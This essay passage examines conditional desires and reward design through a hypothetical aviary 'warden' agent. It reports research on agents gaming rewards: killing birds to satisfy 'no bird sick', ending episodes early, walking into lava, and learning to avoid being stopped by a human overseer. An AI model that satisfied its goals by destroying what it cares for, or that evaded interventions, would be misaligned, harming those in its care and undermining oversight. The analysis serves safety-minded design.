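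### Desires that lapse with time

Tom's desire to eat and the desire for ice cream are both, in the words of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". Parfit's example is wanting to swim when the moon rises, but only if one still wants to then. When people want something for the satisfaction it would bring, their desire is often conditional in this way, because the thing will bring no satisfaction once the desire has gone.

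Other desires are for things we want to happen even if we stop wanting them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train and coming to want her to succeed in life, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire won't last. He wants her to succeed whether or not he still cares by then. Someone who has spent fifty years trying to save Venice has the same kind of desire if he wants the city to be saved even in a future where he no longer cares about it.

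An owner should also decide whether they want the birds to be well even after losing interest in them. If the owner wants this only while still interested, a warden that serves the owner's wishes can cancel its task by making the owner stop caring, instead of removing the birds, and leave the birds sick. If the owner wants the birds well even after losing interest, the designer should write the goal about the birds and not about the owner's current wishes.

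Shaw denies that desires like Tom's require a third status. On Shaw's account, people use "satisfied" in three senses, and McDaniel and Bradley's argument slips between them:

- What the person wants is true.
- The person's state of desire has a true content, much as a true belief does.
- The desire has ended in the normal way, as hunger ends through eating.

Satisfying a desire takes more than ending it. A pill that erased hunger would end the desire to eat without satisfying it. Shaw also quotes Wittgenstein's joke that if a punch in the stomach took away his appetite for an apple, one theory would imply that he had wanted the punch. Conversely, someone with an insatiable hunger can be eating, as he wants to, and still want to eat.

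When Tom loses his appetite and eats anyway, his desire is satisfied in one respect, because he eats. It is unsatisfied in another, because it had already ended and so didn't end normally through eating. When Tom goes to bed without eating, his desire is unsatisfied in both respects, and Shaw accepts that verdict. Calling the desire "frustrated" sounds wrong only if the word means that Tom feels frustrated, and a defender of the standard view can avoid this by writing "unsatisfied" instead.

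Shaw's argument is persuasive about appetites, but its scope is limited. Shaw doesn't claim that no desire could be cancelled, and allows that McDaniel and Bradley's account may solve other puzzles better. The argument also depends on desires that end before the wanted thing happens or fails to happen. The owner's desire for the sick bird's comfort can continue after the bird has died, so the owner can't use the distinction between ending normally and ending early to work out how the death has affected that desire.

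A wish can come true without the person getting what he wanted. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown, 2019) argues that a person who wants something isn't necessarily satisfied by every way of getting it. Someone who wants milk isn't satisfied by spoiled milk, and an owner who wants no sick birds usually wants the sick ones to recover. The warden's software checks only whether "no bird is sick" is true, so if it matters how that becomes true, the designer has to include it in the goal.

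### Where "cancelled" ranks

Even if the owner decides that the desire is conditional and that the bird's death would cancel it, the warden still can't tell whether to kill the bird. A conditional desire implies that satisfying it is better than frustrating it, but not how either compares with cancelling it. A comment under *Desires with Presuppositions* points out this gap. If cancelling the desire is better than frustrating it, an agent that expects it to be frustrated has a reason to cancel it.

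The table shows what each of the five possible rankings implies for a sick bird, ignoring the cost of medicine and any penalty for delay.

| Where "cancelled" ranks | If medicine is certain to cure the bird | If nothing can cure the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Above satisfied | Kill it | Kill it |
| Level with satisfied | Cure it or kill it | Kill it |
| Between satisfied and frustrated | Cure it | Kill it |
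| Level with frustrated | Cure it | Keep it or kill it |
| Below frustrated | Cure it | Keep it |

Under the warden's original instruction, "leave no bird sick", a dead bird (cancellation) is as good as a healthy one (satisfaction). Under a desire for the bird to be "alive and comfortable", a dead bird is as bad as a sick one (frustration), as in Chappell's reading of the tea and sugar. The comment suggests that a conditional desire might imply preferring satisfaction to cancellation. That would rule out the first two rankings, but the warden could still kill a bird it couldn't cure.

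What Chappell calls the obvious option for a utilitarian is to give satisfied desires positive value, frustrated ones negative value and cancelled ones no significance. This puts cancelled in the middle. It sounds neutral, but it can favour killing even when a cure is possible. Let the values of satisfied, frustrated and cancelled be s, f and c, and let p be the chance that treatment works. If the warden has to choose once between treating and killing, killing has the higher expected value when

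p < (c − f) / (s − f)

With s = 1, f = −1 and c = 0, the right-hand side is one half, so the warden kills any bird whose chance of recovery is below 50 percent. If the warden can try the medicine and still kill the bird later, it will treat first, unless the harm of the extra sick days outweighs the value of a possible cure.

With the same numbers, the warden can have reason to kill healthy birds. Suppose all five are well, each has the earlier one-in-a-thousand daily chance of falling sick, and the owner wants any birds in the aviary to stay well all year. Five birds have a 16 percent chance of all staying well, so keeping them has an expected value of −0.68. An empty aviary has a value of 0. A single bird has a 69 percent chance of staying well, for an expected value of 0.39, so the warden does best by killing four birds and keeping one. If the owner instead has a separate desire about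 each bird, keeping each one has an expected value of 0.39, so all five are worth keeping.

A middling value for "cancelled" can be harmless at first and cause trouble later, as a conditional bet shows. The encyclopedia describes a bet that pays 1 if it wins, pays nothing if it loses and returns the stake if the condition fails. Its fair price is the probability of winning, given that the condition holds. Suppose a gambler pays 50 pence for a bet that pays £1 if an evenly matched horse wins, with the money back if the organisers abandon the race. Before the start, abandonment would make no difference to the gambler on average. Once the horse has fallen far behind, abandonment would save nearly the whole stake, so a gambler who could stop the race would have a reason to. A designer who makes an agent's reward conditional has to plan for the agent being in the same position.

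Cancelling a desire is sometimes the right thing to do. One of von Fintel's examples, from the linguist Robert Pasternak, is "If I become a zombie, I want you to shoot me". The speaker would presumably much rather not become a zombie, so they would rather have the desire cancelled than satisfied, and a friend who prevents the transformation has done well. But some ways of cancelling a desire are better than others. If the owner wants the warden to treat any bird that falls sick, the warden can cancel that desire by preventing illness or by killing the birds before they fall ill, and the owner will welcome only the first. A single value for "cancelled" can't distinguish the two, so the designer should assign a separate value to each way the condition can fail.

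"Frustrated" is also too broad. Neither a bird with a slight limp nor a bird in agony is comfortable, but an owner might want to keep the first and put down the second. Parfit describes a person who is dying painfully and decides that lingering on would be worse than dying. He can decide this by considering whether he wants to live through the days ahead, without comparing his pain with what being dead is like. An owner can do the same on the bird's behalf, which amounts to deciding where on the health scale life stops being worth living. Until the owner has decided that, he can't use the fifth bird's health of 0.2 to judge whether to keep it, since rescaling turned the same health into −0.6.

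An owner who also wants the bird to exist can state that as a second desire. Suppose its existence is worth w, and the conditional desire for its comfort is worth 1, −1 or 0 as before. Keeping an incurable bird alive is then worth w − 1 and killing it is worth 0, so the warden keeps it if w is more than 1. For a bird that might recover, treatment has the higher expected value when

p > (1 − w) / 2

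With w = 0.5, the warden treats any bird with more than a 25 percent chance of recovery, compared with 50 percent when existence has no weight. If the owner has the warden kill an incurable bird, the desire for the bird to exist has been outweighed, but frustrating it still counts as a loss of 0.5.

These rankings are all the owner's, but the bird might have its own interest in staying alive. If reasons for living come only from categorical desires, a bird that makes no plans may have no reason to live. Pereira and Timmerman report a related objection to Williams from David Benatar, that young children lack the categorical desires they will have as adults, yet it seems absurd that they have no reason to live into adulthood. Parfit also thinks it defensible to reject what he calls the Lucretian claim, that an event can be bad for someone only if it later makes him suffer or feel regret. Death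 might then be bad even for a bird that never wanted anything beyond its next meal. Whether the owner owes the bird a longer life, or only a good one while it lives, is a question for ethics, where Johann Frick and others discuss reasons that depend on a being's existence.

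## What is owed to a being only because it exists

The owner of an aviary might think that they owe its birds good lives but have no duty to add more. Many people think the same way about children. They believe it would be wrong to have a child certain to be miserable, but not wrong to choose not to have one who would be happy. Jan Narveson first discussed this pair of beliefs in 1967, and philosophers now call it the procreation asymmetry.

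Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, defends the asymmetry by arguing that our reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existence. The warden's instruction is also conditional on existence, and the warden can satisfy it by killing. If Frick's reasons worked the same way, anyone who owed a being a good life could meet that obligation by killing the being.

### People first, then their well-being

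Frick's main opponent is the total utilitarian, who wants to make the sum of everyone's well-being as large as possible. On that view, giving ten more units of well-being to someone alive is no better than creating a new person with ten units, since both add ten to the sum. Frick objects that this treats people as interchangeable containers for well-being. He thinks well-being matters because people matter, and not the other way round. His argument runs roughly as follows:

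1. It matters that a person has well-being only because the person matters.
2. A person matters because of properties that the person has.
3. Someone who never exists has no properties.
4. So if someone never exists, their lack of happiness is no cause for moral concern.
5. So the fact that a person would be happy is not in itself a reason to create them.

Frick thinks people matter because things can go well or badly for them and because they can have reasons and choose ends. A bird may not be able to choose ends, but Frick says his argument doesn't depend on this account. An owner who wants to apply the argument to birds can assume that a being matters if its life can go well or badly for it.

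The fourth step concerns only beings that never exist. A bird the warden kills did exist, so the argument doesn't imply that its loss is unimportant.

Frick compares well-being to promises. If I know that I would break a promise, I have a reason not to make it, but knowing that I would keep it gives me no reason to make it. Once I have made it, the other person has a claim on me. He thinks justice works similarly. We should treat one another justly, but it would be absurd to create more people so that they could do the same. He calls these reasons bearer-dependent because they depend on the existence of someone who has the claim or the well-being.

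### Standards, and where the "if" goes

According to Frick, promises and well-being each set a normative standard, a test that applies to only some of the outcomes an agent could bring about. The ground of a standard is whatever gives it force, which is the other person's claim in the case of a promise and the existence of a being that matters morally in the case of well-being. The standard covers every outcome in which its ground exists at any time. An agent has a reason to avoid a covered outcome that fails the standard, but the standard gives no reason to prefer an outcome that passes to one that it doesn't cover.

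Frick gives an example from outside morality. A climber on Mount Everest needs a working oxygen mask. Not having one is a reason to stay off the mountain, but having one isn't a reason to climb it.

Now suppose the owner is deciding whether to incubate an egg. If the chick would be in pain all its life, hatching it fails the standard, so the owner has a reason to leave the egg alone. If the chick would have a good life, hatching it passes, but the standard doesn't cover the outcome of leaving the egg alone, so it allows either choice.

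Frick states the requirement as a reason to make a conditional true:

I have reason to (if I create a person, make that person's life worth living).

This is a wide-scope reason, because "I have reason to" governs the whole conditional. In a narrow-scope reason, it governs only the second half:

If I create a person, I have reason to (make that person's life worth living).

The difference between the two readings matters when the chick can't have a good life. On the narrow reading, the owner has no reason to give the chick a good life until it exists, so nothing counts against incubating an egg whose chick is bound to suffer. Once the chick hatches, the owner has a reason to do something impossible. On the wide reading, the owner has a reason from the start to avoid having a chick that lives a bad life, and can act on it by not incubating the egg.

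A wide-scope reason doesn't usually yield a reason to do what the second half describes, even when the first half is true. Frick's comparison is with necessity. It is necessarily true that if there is water in the glass, there is something in the glass. But when there is water in it, it still isn't necessary that there is something in it, because the glass could have been empty. Frick therefore relies on two more limited rules, adapted from Patricia Greenspan. Given a reason to (if I do p, do q):

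- If I can no longer change the fact that I do p, I have a reason to do q.
- If I can't change the fact that I fail to do q, I have a reason not to do p.

Under the second rule, the owner should not incubate an egg if the chick is bound to suffer. Neither rule gives the owner a reason to incubate an egg whose chick would be happy.

### Whether killing satisfies the reason

The warden satisfies "if there is a bird, it is healthy" by making sure there is no bird, which makes the first half false. Frick's requirement can't be satisfied this way once the person exists, because its first half is "I create a person" and no later act can make that false. The creator therefore has an unconditional reason to make the person's life worth living, and killing the person doesn't remove that reason.

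The word "ever" in the definition of a standard also keeps the standard in force after a being dies. Frick says he needs it because we can have reasons to keep promises to people who have since died. A man who promised to walk his neighbour's dog doesn't free himself from the promise by killing the neighbour. Likewise, a bird that died this morning did exist, so the standard still covers the outcome. A desire for the bird's comfort might count as cancelled when the bird dies, but the standard continues to apply to the life it had.

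The warden didn't create the birds, but its designer can borrow the tense. Compare two goals:

- If the bird exists now, it is well now.
- If the bird ever exists, its life as a whole is worth living.

The warden can escape the "now" goal on any day by killing the bird before that day's check. Frick describes a similar escape in his discussion of means and ends. Suppose I have reason to ensure that if I have an end, I take the necessary means to it. As long as I can still take the means, I can also comply by giving up the end, so I never get an unconditional reason to take the means. In the same way, a warden that can make "the bird exists now" false never gets an unconditional reason to treat the bird.

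A program that loops over the birds currently in the aviary is checking the "now" goal, whatever its designer intended. To check the "ever" goal, it needs a permanent record of every bird that has lived there and must include the dead ones in its calculation.

An agent that counts only those who actually exist at some time, given what it does, can be left without a stable answer. Frick imagines having to create either J, who would live in agony for 25 years, or K, who would live in agony for 50. If the agent creates J, only J counts, and it should have created K, because that wouldn't have been bad for J. If it creates K, then by the same reasoning it should have created J. The agent can avoid this problem by judging each outcome by the lives it contains, whichever outcome comes about, and then comparing the results, which makes J's 25 years the lesser evil.

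### A short good life

Frick requires only that the life be worth living. Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, adopts Jeff McMahan's account, on which a life is worth living if the things in it that are good in themselves for the person outweigh the things that are bad in themselves. Even a very short life can meet this standard.

To apply this to the birds, the owner needs to measure a bird's welfare, meaning how good its life is for it, separately from its health. Suppose a day in good health adds 1 to a bird's welfare. The owner judges that a day with the fifth bird's illness, at health 0.2, is slightly worse for the bird than not being alive that day, and scores it −0.3. The bird was well for 60 days before it fell ill and would otherwise live for another 100.

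| What the warden does | Welfare over the bird's whole life | Life worth living? |
|---|---|---|
| Cures it after two more sick days | 60 − 0.6 + 98 = 157.4 | Yes |
| Kills it now | 60 | Yes |
| Leaves it sick | 60 − 30 = 30 | Yes |

All three acts meet the bare threshold, so it gives the warden no reason to prefer one. It doesn't even give the warden a reason to use the medicine, because the bird's good days have already made up for the bad ones to come.

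The threshold can also give the warden a reason to kill healthy birds. Suppose the designer rewards it for the probability that each bird's life turns out to be worth living. A bird with 60 good days behind it is certain to pass if it dies now. If it lives on, there is a small chance that a long illness will bring its total below zero. The warden therefore does best by killing each bird as soon as its total is positive. Dead birds still count because the goal covers every bird that ever exists, but the goal also has to make a longer good life count for more than a shorter one.

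Frick's full account does this with what he calls the Principle of Greater Satisfaction. He holds that outcomes can satisfy a standard to different degrees, and that if the same being exists in two outcomes, there is a reason to choose the one in which its life goes better. In the example, the principle ranks curing the bird first, killing it second and leaving it sick last. It also gives the warden a reason to let a healthy bird live, since each further good day makes its life go better. This fits Frick's view that saving a life is an ordinary benefit to someone who already exists, unlike the supposed benefit of being created.

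The principle still favours killing a bird with no chance of recovery, because every further day lowers the bird's total. An owner would need another reason to keep such a bird alive.

### Objections to Frick's argument

*Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020) presents a later version of Frick's argument and has drawn several replies. Richard Chappell points out that aiming at "if p, then q" is logically the same as aiming to avoid "p and not q". If p is "there is a bird" and q is "it has a good life", the aim is only to avoid birds with bad lives, and a happy bird fulfils it no better than no bird at all. Chappell accepts this for promises, since keeping a promise achieves nothing morally beyond not breaking it. But he finds it disrespectful to think of people this way, because it implies that their lives can make the world worse but never better.

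Frick can partly answer Chappell. His Principle of Greater Satisfaction ranks good lives above merely adequate ones, so it does more than avoid bad lives. He also argues elsewhere in the dissertation that his view is compatible with moral concern for humanity's long-term survival. But neither point gives us a reason to create a happy being for that being's own sake, which Chappell thinks is missing. Chappell is right that the conditional alone doesn't provide this reason, so an owner who wants happy birds to exist has to state that as a separate goal.

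Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, criticizes the analogy between creating happy people and making promises. If you are going to bring a friend cookies anyway, promising to do so and keeping the promise does the friend no more good than just bringing the cookies. A utilitarian can therefore explain why you have no reason to make the promise without supposing that reasons to do good are conditional. But a happy life is good for the person who lives it, so this explanation doesn't apply to creating happy people.

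The analogy with justice fails for the length of life, which matters more for the warden. Aaron notes that we have a reason to extend someone's life if the extra years would be happy. Nobody thinks we should extend people's lives merely so that they can go on treating one another justly. A designer who modelled the care of birds on justice or promise-keeping could therefore build a warden that never wronged a bird but had no reason to keep one alive.

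Aaron also constructs a mirror image of Frick's requirement:

I have reason to make it false that (if I create a person, I do not make them happy).

The only way to comply with the mirror-image requirement is to create a person and make them happy. Someone who accepted both requirements would have a reason to create happy people as well as a reason not to create miserable ones, and the asymmetry would disappear. Frick can reply that his five-step argument rules out the mirror-image requirement, but then his defense of the asymmetry depends entirely on that argument.

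Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, argue that some reasons concerning a particular being don't depend on its existence. For example, an owner has a reason not to hatch a chick that would suffer, and this reason holds even if the chick never exists. Frick therefore has to explain why the reason to create a happy being would depend on its existence. Bykvist and Campbell conclude that he explains the asymmetry only by appealing to a further asymmetry, which he leaves unexplained.

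Frick answers that a world in which the chick suffers contains someone whose suffering is a cause for concern, while a world without the happy chick contains no one who is missing out. But a critic can reply that if the happy chick exists, its happiness counts in favour of the world it lives in. Frick needs to show that a being's misery can count against its world while its happiness can't count for it. He seems to assume this rather than prove it, so the objection succeeds against his claim to have explained the asymmetry, though the asymmetry itself might still be true.

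Some objections concern the exact wording. Bykvist and Campbell point out that a life in which good and bad exactly balance isn't worth living, so Frick's requirement gives a reason not to create it, although nothing seems wrong with creating it. Changing "worth living" to "at least neutral" solves this. Aaron notes that Frick's rules apply only when a life would unalterably be bad, but a breeder usually has to act on what is foreseeable.

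Aaron also objects to Frick's view that someone who is going to create one of two people has a reason to choose the happier one. Frick supports this view by comparison with other standards, such as fair pay. Aaron imagines hiring one of two graphic designers, both of whom would be clearly well paid. One would receive $4,000 after tax and the other $5,000, but each plans to buy the same computer, which costs the better-paid designer $1,000 more. People tend to think it doesn't matter which designer gets the job, even though one would have a higher wage. This casts doubt on comparing how well two different beings' standards are satisfied. It casts less doubt on the comparison that protects a living bird, because that comparison is between a longer and a shorter life for the same bird.

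None of this gives the warden permission to kill. Frick and his critics disagree about birds that haven't hatched, but both accept that there are reasons to make an existing life go better. If the warden can breed or buy birds, its designer has to decide whether a new bird's happiness counts in favour of acquiring it. Otherwise, the designer can leave the dispute open.

### Minimizing suffering

Older arguments about killing concern moral theories that count welfare regardless of who has it. Strong negative utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right if it leaves the least total suffering. It closely resembles the warden's instruction, with suffering in place of sickness. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected that it would require anyone who could destroy the human race painlessly to do so. Ingemar Hedenius had made a similar argument in Swedish three years earlier, against his own theory, as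 Knutsson (2019) recounts in *The world destruction argument*.

The objection applies even when the world is good. In another case Knutsson discusses, the world has become a paradise where only a little mild, brief suffering remains, and someone can kill everyone instantly. Negative utilitarianism favours the killing because, on this view, no amount of happiness can make up for the remaining suffering.

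Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, revises the theory to avoid this result by basing value on needs instead of pleasure and pain. According to a reply, *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator*, the hope is that negative utilitarianism would then not recommend ending the existence of people who suffer. If a being needs to go on living, killing it frustrates that need, which counts against the act. But if the theory counted only the unmet needs of beings that are alive now, killing a being would remove all its needs from the calculation, including the need to live.

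### Average and total welfare

Average utilitarians want average well-being to be as high as possible. If they count only those alive at the moment, they can raise the average by killing anyone below it, just as the warden whose goal is high average health can by killing any bird below the average. Averaging over everyone who ever lives largely removes this incentive.

Suppose four birds gain 1 a day and a frail fifth bird gains 0.5. All have lived for 60 days and have 100 left. Over their whole lives, the four birds gain 160 each and the frail bird gains 80, for an average of 144. If the warden kills the frail bird now, its lifetime total is 30 and the average falls to 134.

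The lifetime average can still favour killing a bird with a good life to prevent its offspring from existing, even when the offspring would have a good life too. If the frail bird lives and raises one chick with a lifetime total of 50, the average over the six birds is about 128. Killing the frail bird before it breeds gives 134. Taking the egg would raise the average further, but if the warden can't do that, it has a reason to kill the bird.

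Killing the frail bird would lower total welfare, because each day it lives adds some. Killing the sick bird, whose welfare is −0.3, would raise today's total from 3.7 to 4.

A total utilitarian counts future days as well as today. Suppose the sick bird has 100 days left and a medicine takes 20 of them to work. Treatment lowers welfare by 20 × 0.3 = 6 units, and a cure brings 80 good days. If the warden can kill the bird after a failed treatment, treating it is better than killing it now whenever the chance of a cure is above 7.5 percent. If the warden would have to keep the bird after a failure, the chance must be above about 29 percent. A warden that looked only at today's total would kill the bird even if the medicine were certain to work.

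These results depend on whether the bird's days are worse than nothing, and experts can disagree about that. Knutsson reports two estimates of the lifetime welfare of American farm animals, on a scale from −10 to 10. For chickens raised for meat, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave 3 and the animal-welfare expert Sara Shields gave −8. Assuming the chickens' remaining days were like the rest of their lives, a machine that maximized total welfare would have a reason to keep them alive if Norwood was right and to kill them if Shields was right.

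Philosophers who raise the world-destruction argument against negative utilitarianism often prefer a theory that gives happiness and suffering equal weight, such as total utilitarianism. Knutsson replies that their theory faces comparable cases. Total utilitarianism also favours killing everyone painlessly if future welfare would otherwise sum to less than zero and no alternative would do better. The beings alive now needn't be unhappy, because the suffering might all come later.

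The same can happen in an aviary. Suppose two male birds and three hens each have 100 good days left, but they will have 200 chicks that mostly starve, with an average lifetime welfare of −3. Total future welfare is then 500 − 600 = −100, compared with 0 for an empty aviary. If the warden has no gentler way to stop the breeding, it gets the highest total, 300, by killing the two males, even though both would have had good lives.

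Total utilitarianism also favours killing everyone, even in a paradise, if the killer can replace them with beings whose total welfare is slightly higher. Negative utilitarianism would forbid some of these replacements, because the new population could be large enough to suffer more in total. Knutsson concludes that arguments of this kind are at least as persuasive against total utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism. That is a reason not to use them to choose between the two theories, but it doesn't make either theory safe to give to the warden.

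Utilitarians often respond to such cases by saying that killing would rarely produce the best results in real life, or that people do more good by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating. The first response does little to reassure the owner, since killing a bird is easy and the warden may face no further consequences. The second helps only if the designer gives the warden those rules.

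Frick's account differs most clearly from total utilitarianism over replacement. Suppose the warden could incubate an egg whose chick would gain 1.1 units of welfare a day for 100 days, but would have to make room by killing a healthy bird, which would lose 100 units. The swap raises the total by 10, so a total utilitarian favours it. On Frick's account, the bird's loss counts against the swap and the chick's future happiness is no reason to hatch it, so the warden should leave the egg alone. If the chick has already hatched and will die without a place in the aviary, its 110 units count as well. A warden that weighed only the benefits to the two birds would then kill the older one, unless its designer had added a separate rule against killing.

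## Setting the reward for states in which the thing is gone

Once the owner has decided how bad a bird's death would be, the designer has to express this as a number. Even if the designer ignores days when the bird is gone, the reward function still gives them a value. Under the reward of −1 per sick day, each of those days gets 0, the same as a day when the bird is well.

Often nobody chose that zero. A program that adds up penalties over the birds in the aviary adds nothing for a bird that isn't there. Training software can introduce a zero too. Many tasks run in episodes, and an episode ends when the system enters a terminal state, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines as a state that leads only back to itself and pays 0 reward. *ReBound* (2026), on training vehicles to drive, gives the standard formula for the number that such software learns to predict:

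target = r + γ(1 − c) × (estimated value of the next state)

Here r is the reward for the current step, and c is 1 if the vehicle has just crashed and 0 otherwise. After a crash the second term disappears, so the software treats everything that would have followed as worth 0. The crash is therefore a loss if driving on would have earned positive rewards, and an improvement if it would have earned negative ones. A designer who ends the warden's episode when a bird dies likewise makes everything after the death worth 0.

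### When removal pays

An agent gains by removing the object of its goal when

return after removal − cost of removing > return from keeping the object

The return from keeping the object is the most the agent can earn with the object still there. The reward the agent loses by removing the object includes any penalty the designer attaches to removal.

Suppose again that the warden receives −1 for each day on which a bird is sick and that γ is 0.9. This time the medicine takes five days to work, and killing the bird takes one day, so that day still counts as a sick one. The returns are:

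- Cure: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 − 0.6561 = −4.0951, or about −4.10
- Kill: −1
- Leave sick forever: −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10

Killing the bird earns the warden about 3.10 more reward than curing it, so a one-off penalty on the day of the killing has to exceed that to make the warden use the medicine. If the bird can't be cured, leaving it alive earns −10, and the penalty has to exceed 9 to stop the warden from killing it.

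For a cure that takes n days, the penalty has to exceed

(γ − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

The penalty needed to stop the warden from killing a sick bird depends on how long the cure takes and on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, it is 5.51 for a ten-day cure, 7.78 for a twenty-day cure, and 9 for an incurable bird. With γ = 0.99, the penalty needed for an incurable bird rises to 99. Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 10 with γ = 0.9, confirms that the warden never kills, and later raises γ to 0.99 so that the warden plans further ahead. The warden will now kill any bird that would take 12 days or more to cure.

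If the reward is total health instead, the warden earns 4.2 a day while the fifth bird is sick, 5 a day once it is well and 4 a day once it is dead. The discount weights of the five sick days sum to 4.0951, and those of all later days sum to 0.9⁵ / 0.1 = 5.9049.

- Cure: 4.2 × 4.0951 + 5 × 5.9049 = 17.20 + 29.52 = 46.7
- Kill: 4.2 + 4 × (0.9 / 0.1) = 4.2 + 36 = 40.2
- Leave sick forever: 4.2 / 0.1 = 42

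Under total health, curing the bird is best even without a penalty for killing it. A dead bird contributes 0 under both rewards, but 0 is the most a living bird can contribute under the first reward and the least it can contribute under total health.

### Agents that end their own episodes

Most of the experimental evidence comes from agents that end their own episodes rather than remove something in their care. The same inequality applies, with the end of the episode replacing the bird's death.

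Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied agents that learn by imitating an expert. The reward is based on the output of a second program, the discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a move is the expert's. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. The software counts all reward after an episode ends as 0, so the first formula gives the agent a reason to prolong episodes and the second gives it a reason to end them early. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these effects survival bias and termination bias.

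Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second and almost nothing for stepping back from the middle to the start, which the expert never does. With a discount factor of 0.99, copying the expert exactly returns 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77. Stepping back once and repeating the first move before going to the goal returns 0.3 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.477 = 1.06, so the agent gets more reward by taking this detour than by imitating the expert.

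They also trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. The discriminator output 0.5 for every input, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. It still scored around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, because an agent can score well just by not falling over. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned what its designers were trying to teach it.

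In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned the three-state example into a pair of tests. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or leave the second state for a terminal one. One test gives a reward of +1 for every step, so the agent should keep moving between the two states. The other gives −1, so the agent should enter the terminal state as soon as it can. Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds. Two implementations of a popular imitation algorithm matched the expert in the +1 test and did worse than random in the −1 test. A third implementation of the same algorithm did the reverse. With only one of the tests, some of the biased implementations would have looked perfect.

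### Giving absence a reward of its own

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to treat the state after the end as one that goes on paying a reward, which the discriminator learns from the expert's demonstrations. If that reward is a per step, ending the episode adds

γa / (1 − γ)

to the return, instead of 0. With this change, an agent learned to make a simulated robot arm reach for and push blocks from human demonstrations. With the positive formula and the usual zero, it had failed completely after 600 demonstrations.

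The warden has no demonstrations to learn from, so its designer has to choose the value of a. Suppose each day the fifth bird is missing gives a reward of −0.5. Killing the bird then returns −1 − 9 × 0.5 = −5.5, which is worse than the five-day cure at −4.10 but better than leaving an incurable bird sick at −10. The warden will treat the bird if the cure takes up to seven days and kill it if the cure would take longer.

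A daily penalty for the bird's absence also covers deaths that a penalty for killing would miss. If the bird would die after two days without medicine, neglecting it returns −1.9, and the warden avoids the killing penalty because it didn't kill the bird. With the daily absence penalty, neglect returns −1.9 − 0.5 × 8.1 = −5.95, so the warden does better by giving the medicine.

A single reward for absence isn't enough if the object can go missing in several ways. Jena and colleagues tested agents in a room with four doors, where opening any door ended the episode but only the red one counted as success. Agents with a learned reward for the terminal state succeeded 26 percent of the time, about as often as if they had picked doors at random. They received the same reward for reaching that state whichever door they opened. A bird can leave the aviary because it has died or because the owner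 has given it to a neighbour. If the warden loses 0.5 a day in both cases, it has a reason to obstruct the gift. The designer needs to record why each bird is missing and set a separate reward for each cause.

Jena and colleagues' own remedy was the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. It succeeded 97 percent of the time with the four doors. But Kostrikov and colleagues had found that an agent trained with this formula learns to end episodes early, because its moves are easy to tell from the expert's at the start of training and its rewards are therefore mostly negative. Jena and colleagues tested only tasks that an agent is supposed to finish, where this does less harm than in tasks that require it to survive, so their results don't show that the formula would be safe for a warden, whose task has no finish.

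Some episodes end only because the designer stops the recording, and training shouldn't treat the last recorded state as final. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes training in which a human expert could stop the agent, ending the episode. Even when the added reward was always zero, the agent learned to avoid being stopped above all else, and its success rate collapsed. The remedy was to end the episode but keep using the software's estimate of the next state's value. The designer of the warden should do the same when a training session ends at midnight. When one bird dies, the episode should continue, because the other four still need care.

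### An agent that ran out of rewards

An agent can also end its episode because it has little left to gain. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, so this source of reward can run out. Its reward also rises or falls by 0.1 with each point of health it gains or loses. An agent that starves therefore loses reward, but walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty. Of 10,000 episodes, 69.0 percent ended in lava.

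Consider an agent at full health that has completed every achievement. It can earn more only by regaining health, and it has to lose health first. If it loses a point now and regains it ten steps later, with γ = 0.99, its return changes by

−0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ −0.01

In 99.2 percent of the cases where the agent walked into lava, it was low on food, water or energy and so would soon have started losing health. Ending the episode gives a reward of 0, which is slightly better than the reward for losing health.

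This explanation doesn't account for every case. The agent predicted a negative future return just before 72 percent of the lava deaths, so some of the other deaths may have been accidents. Of the episodes in which the agent never collected a diamond, 64.2 percent also ended in lava, although the reward for the diamond was still available. The agent collected a diamond in only 35.0 percent of episodes, so it may have been unlikely to earn that reward.

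Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for any death. This agent stopped ending its episodes this way and did better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant. They trained each version only once, so the exact percentages could differ in another run.

### The sign of the reward in theory

The same zero appears in the theory of AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it stops observing and acting. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a state with a reward of 0 forever, although nobody explicitly set that reward.

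The paper then considers an agent that knows its environment and always has some action whose value isn't zero. Death has a value of zero. The agent won't take an action that is certain to kill it immediately if its rewards are never negative, but it will take such an action whenever one is available if its rewards are always negative. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

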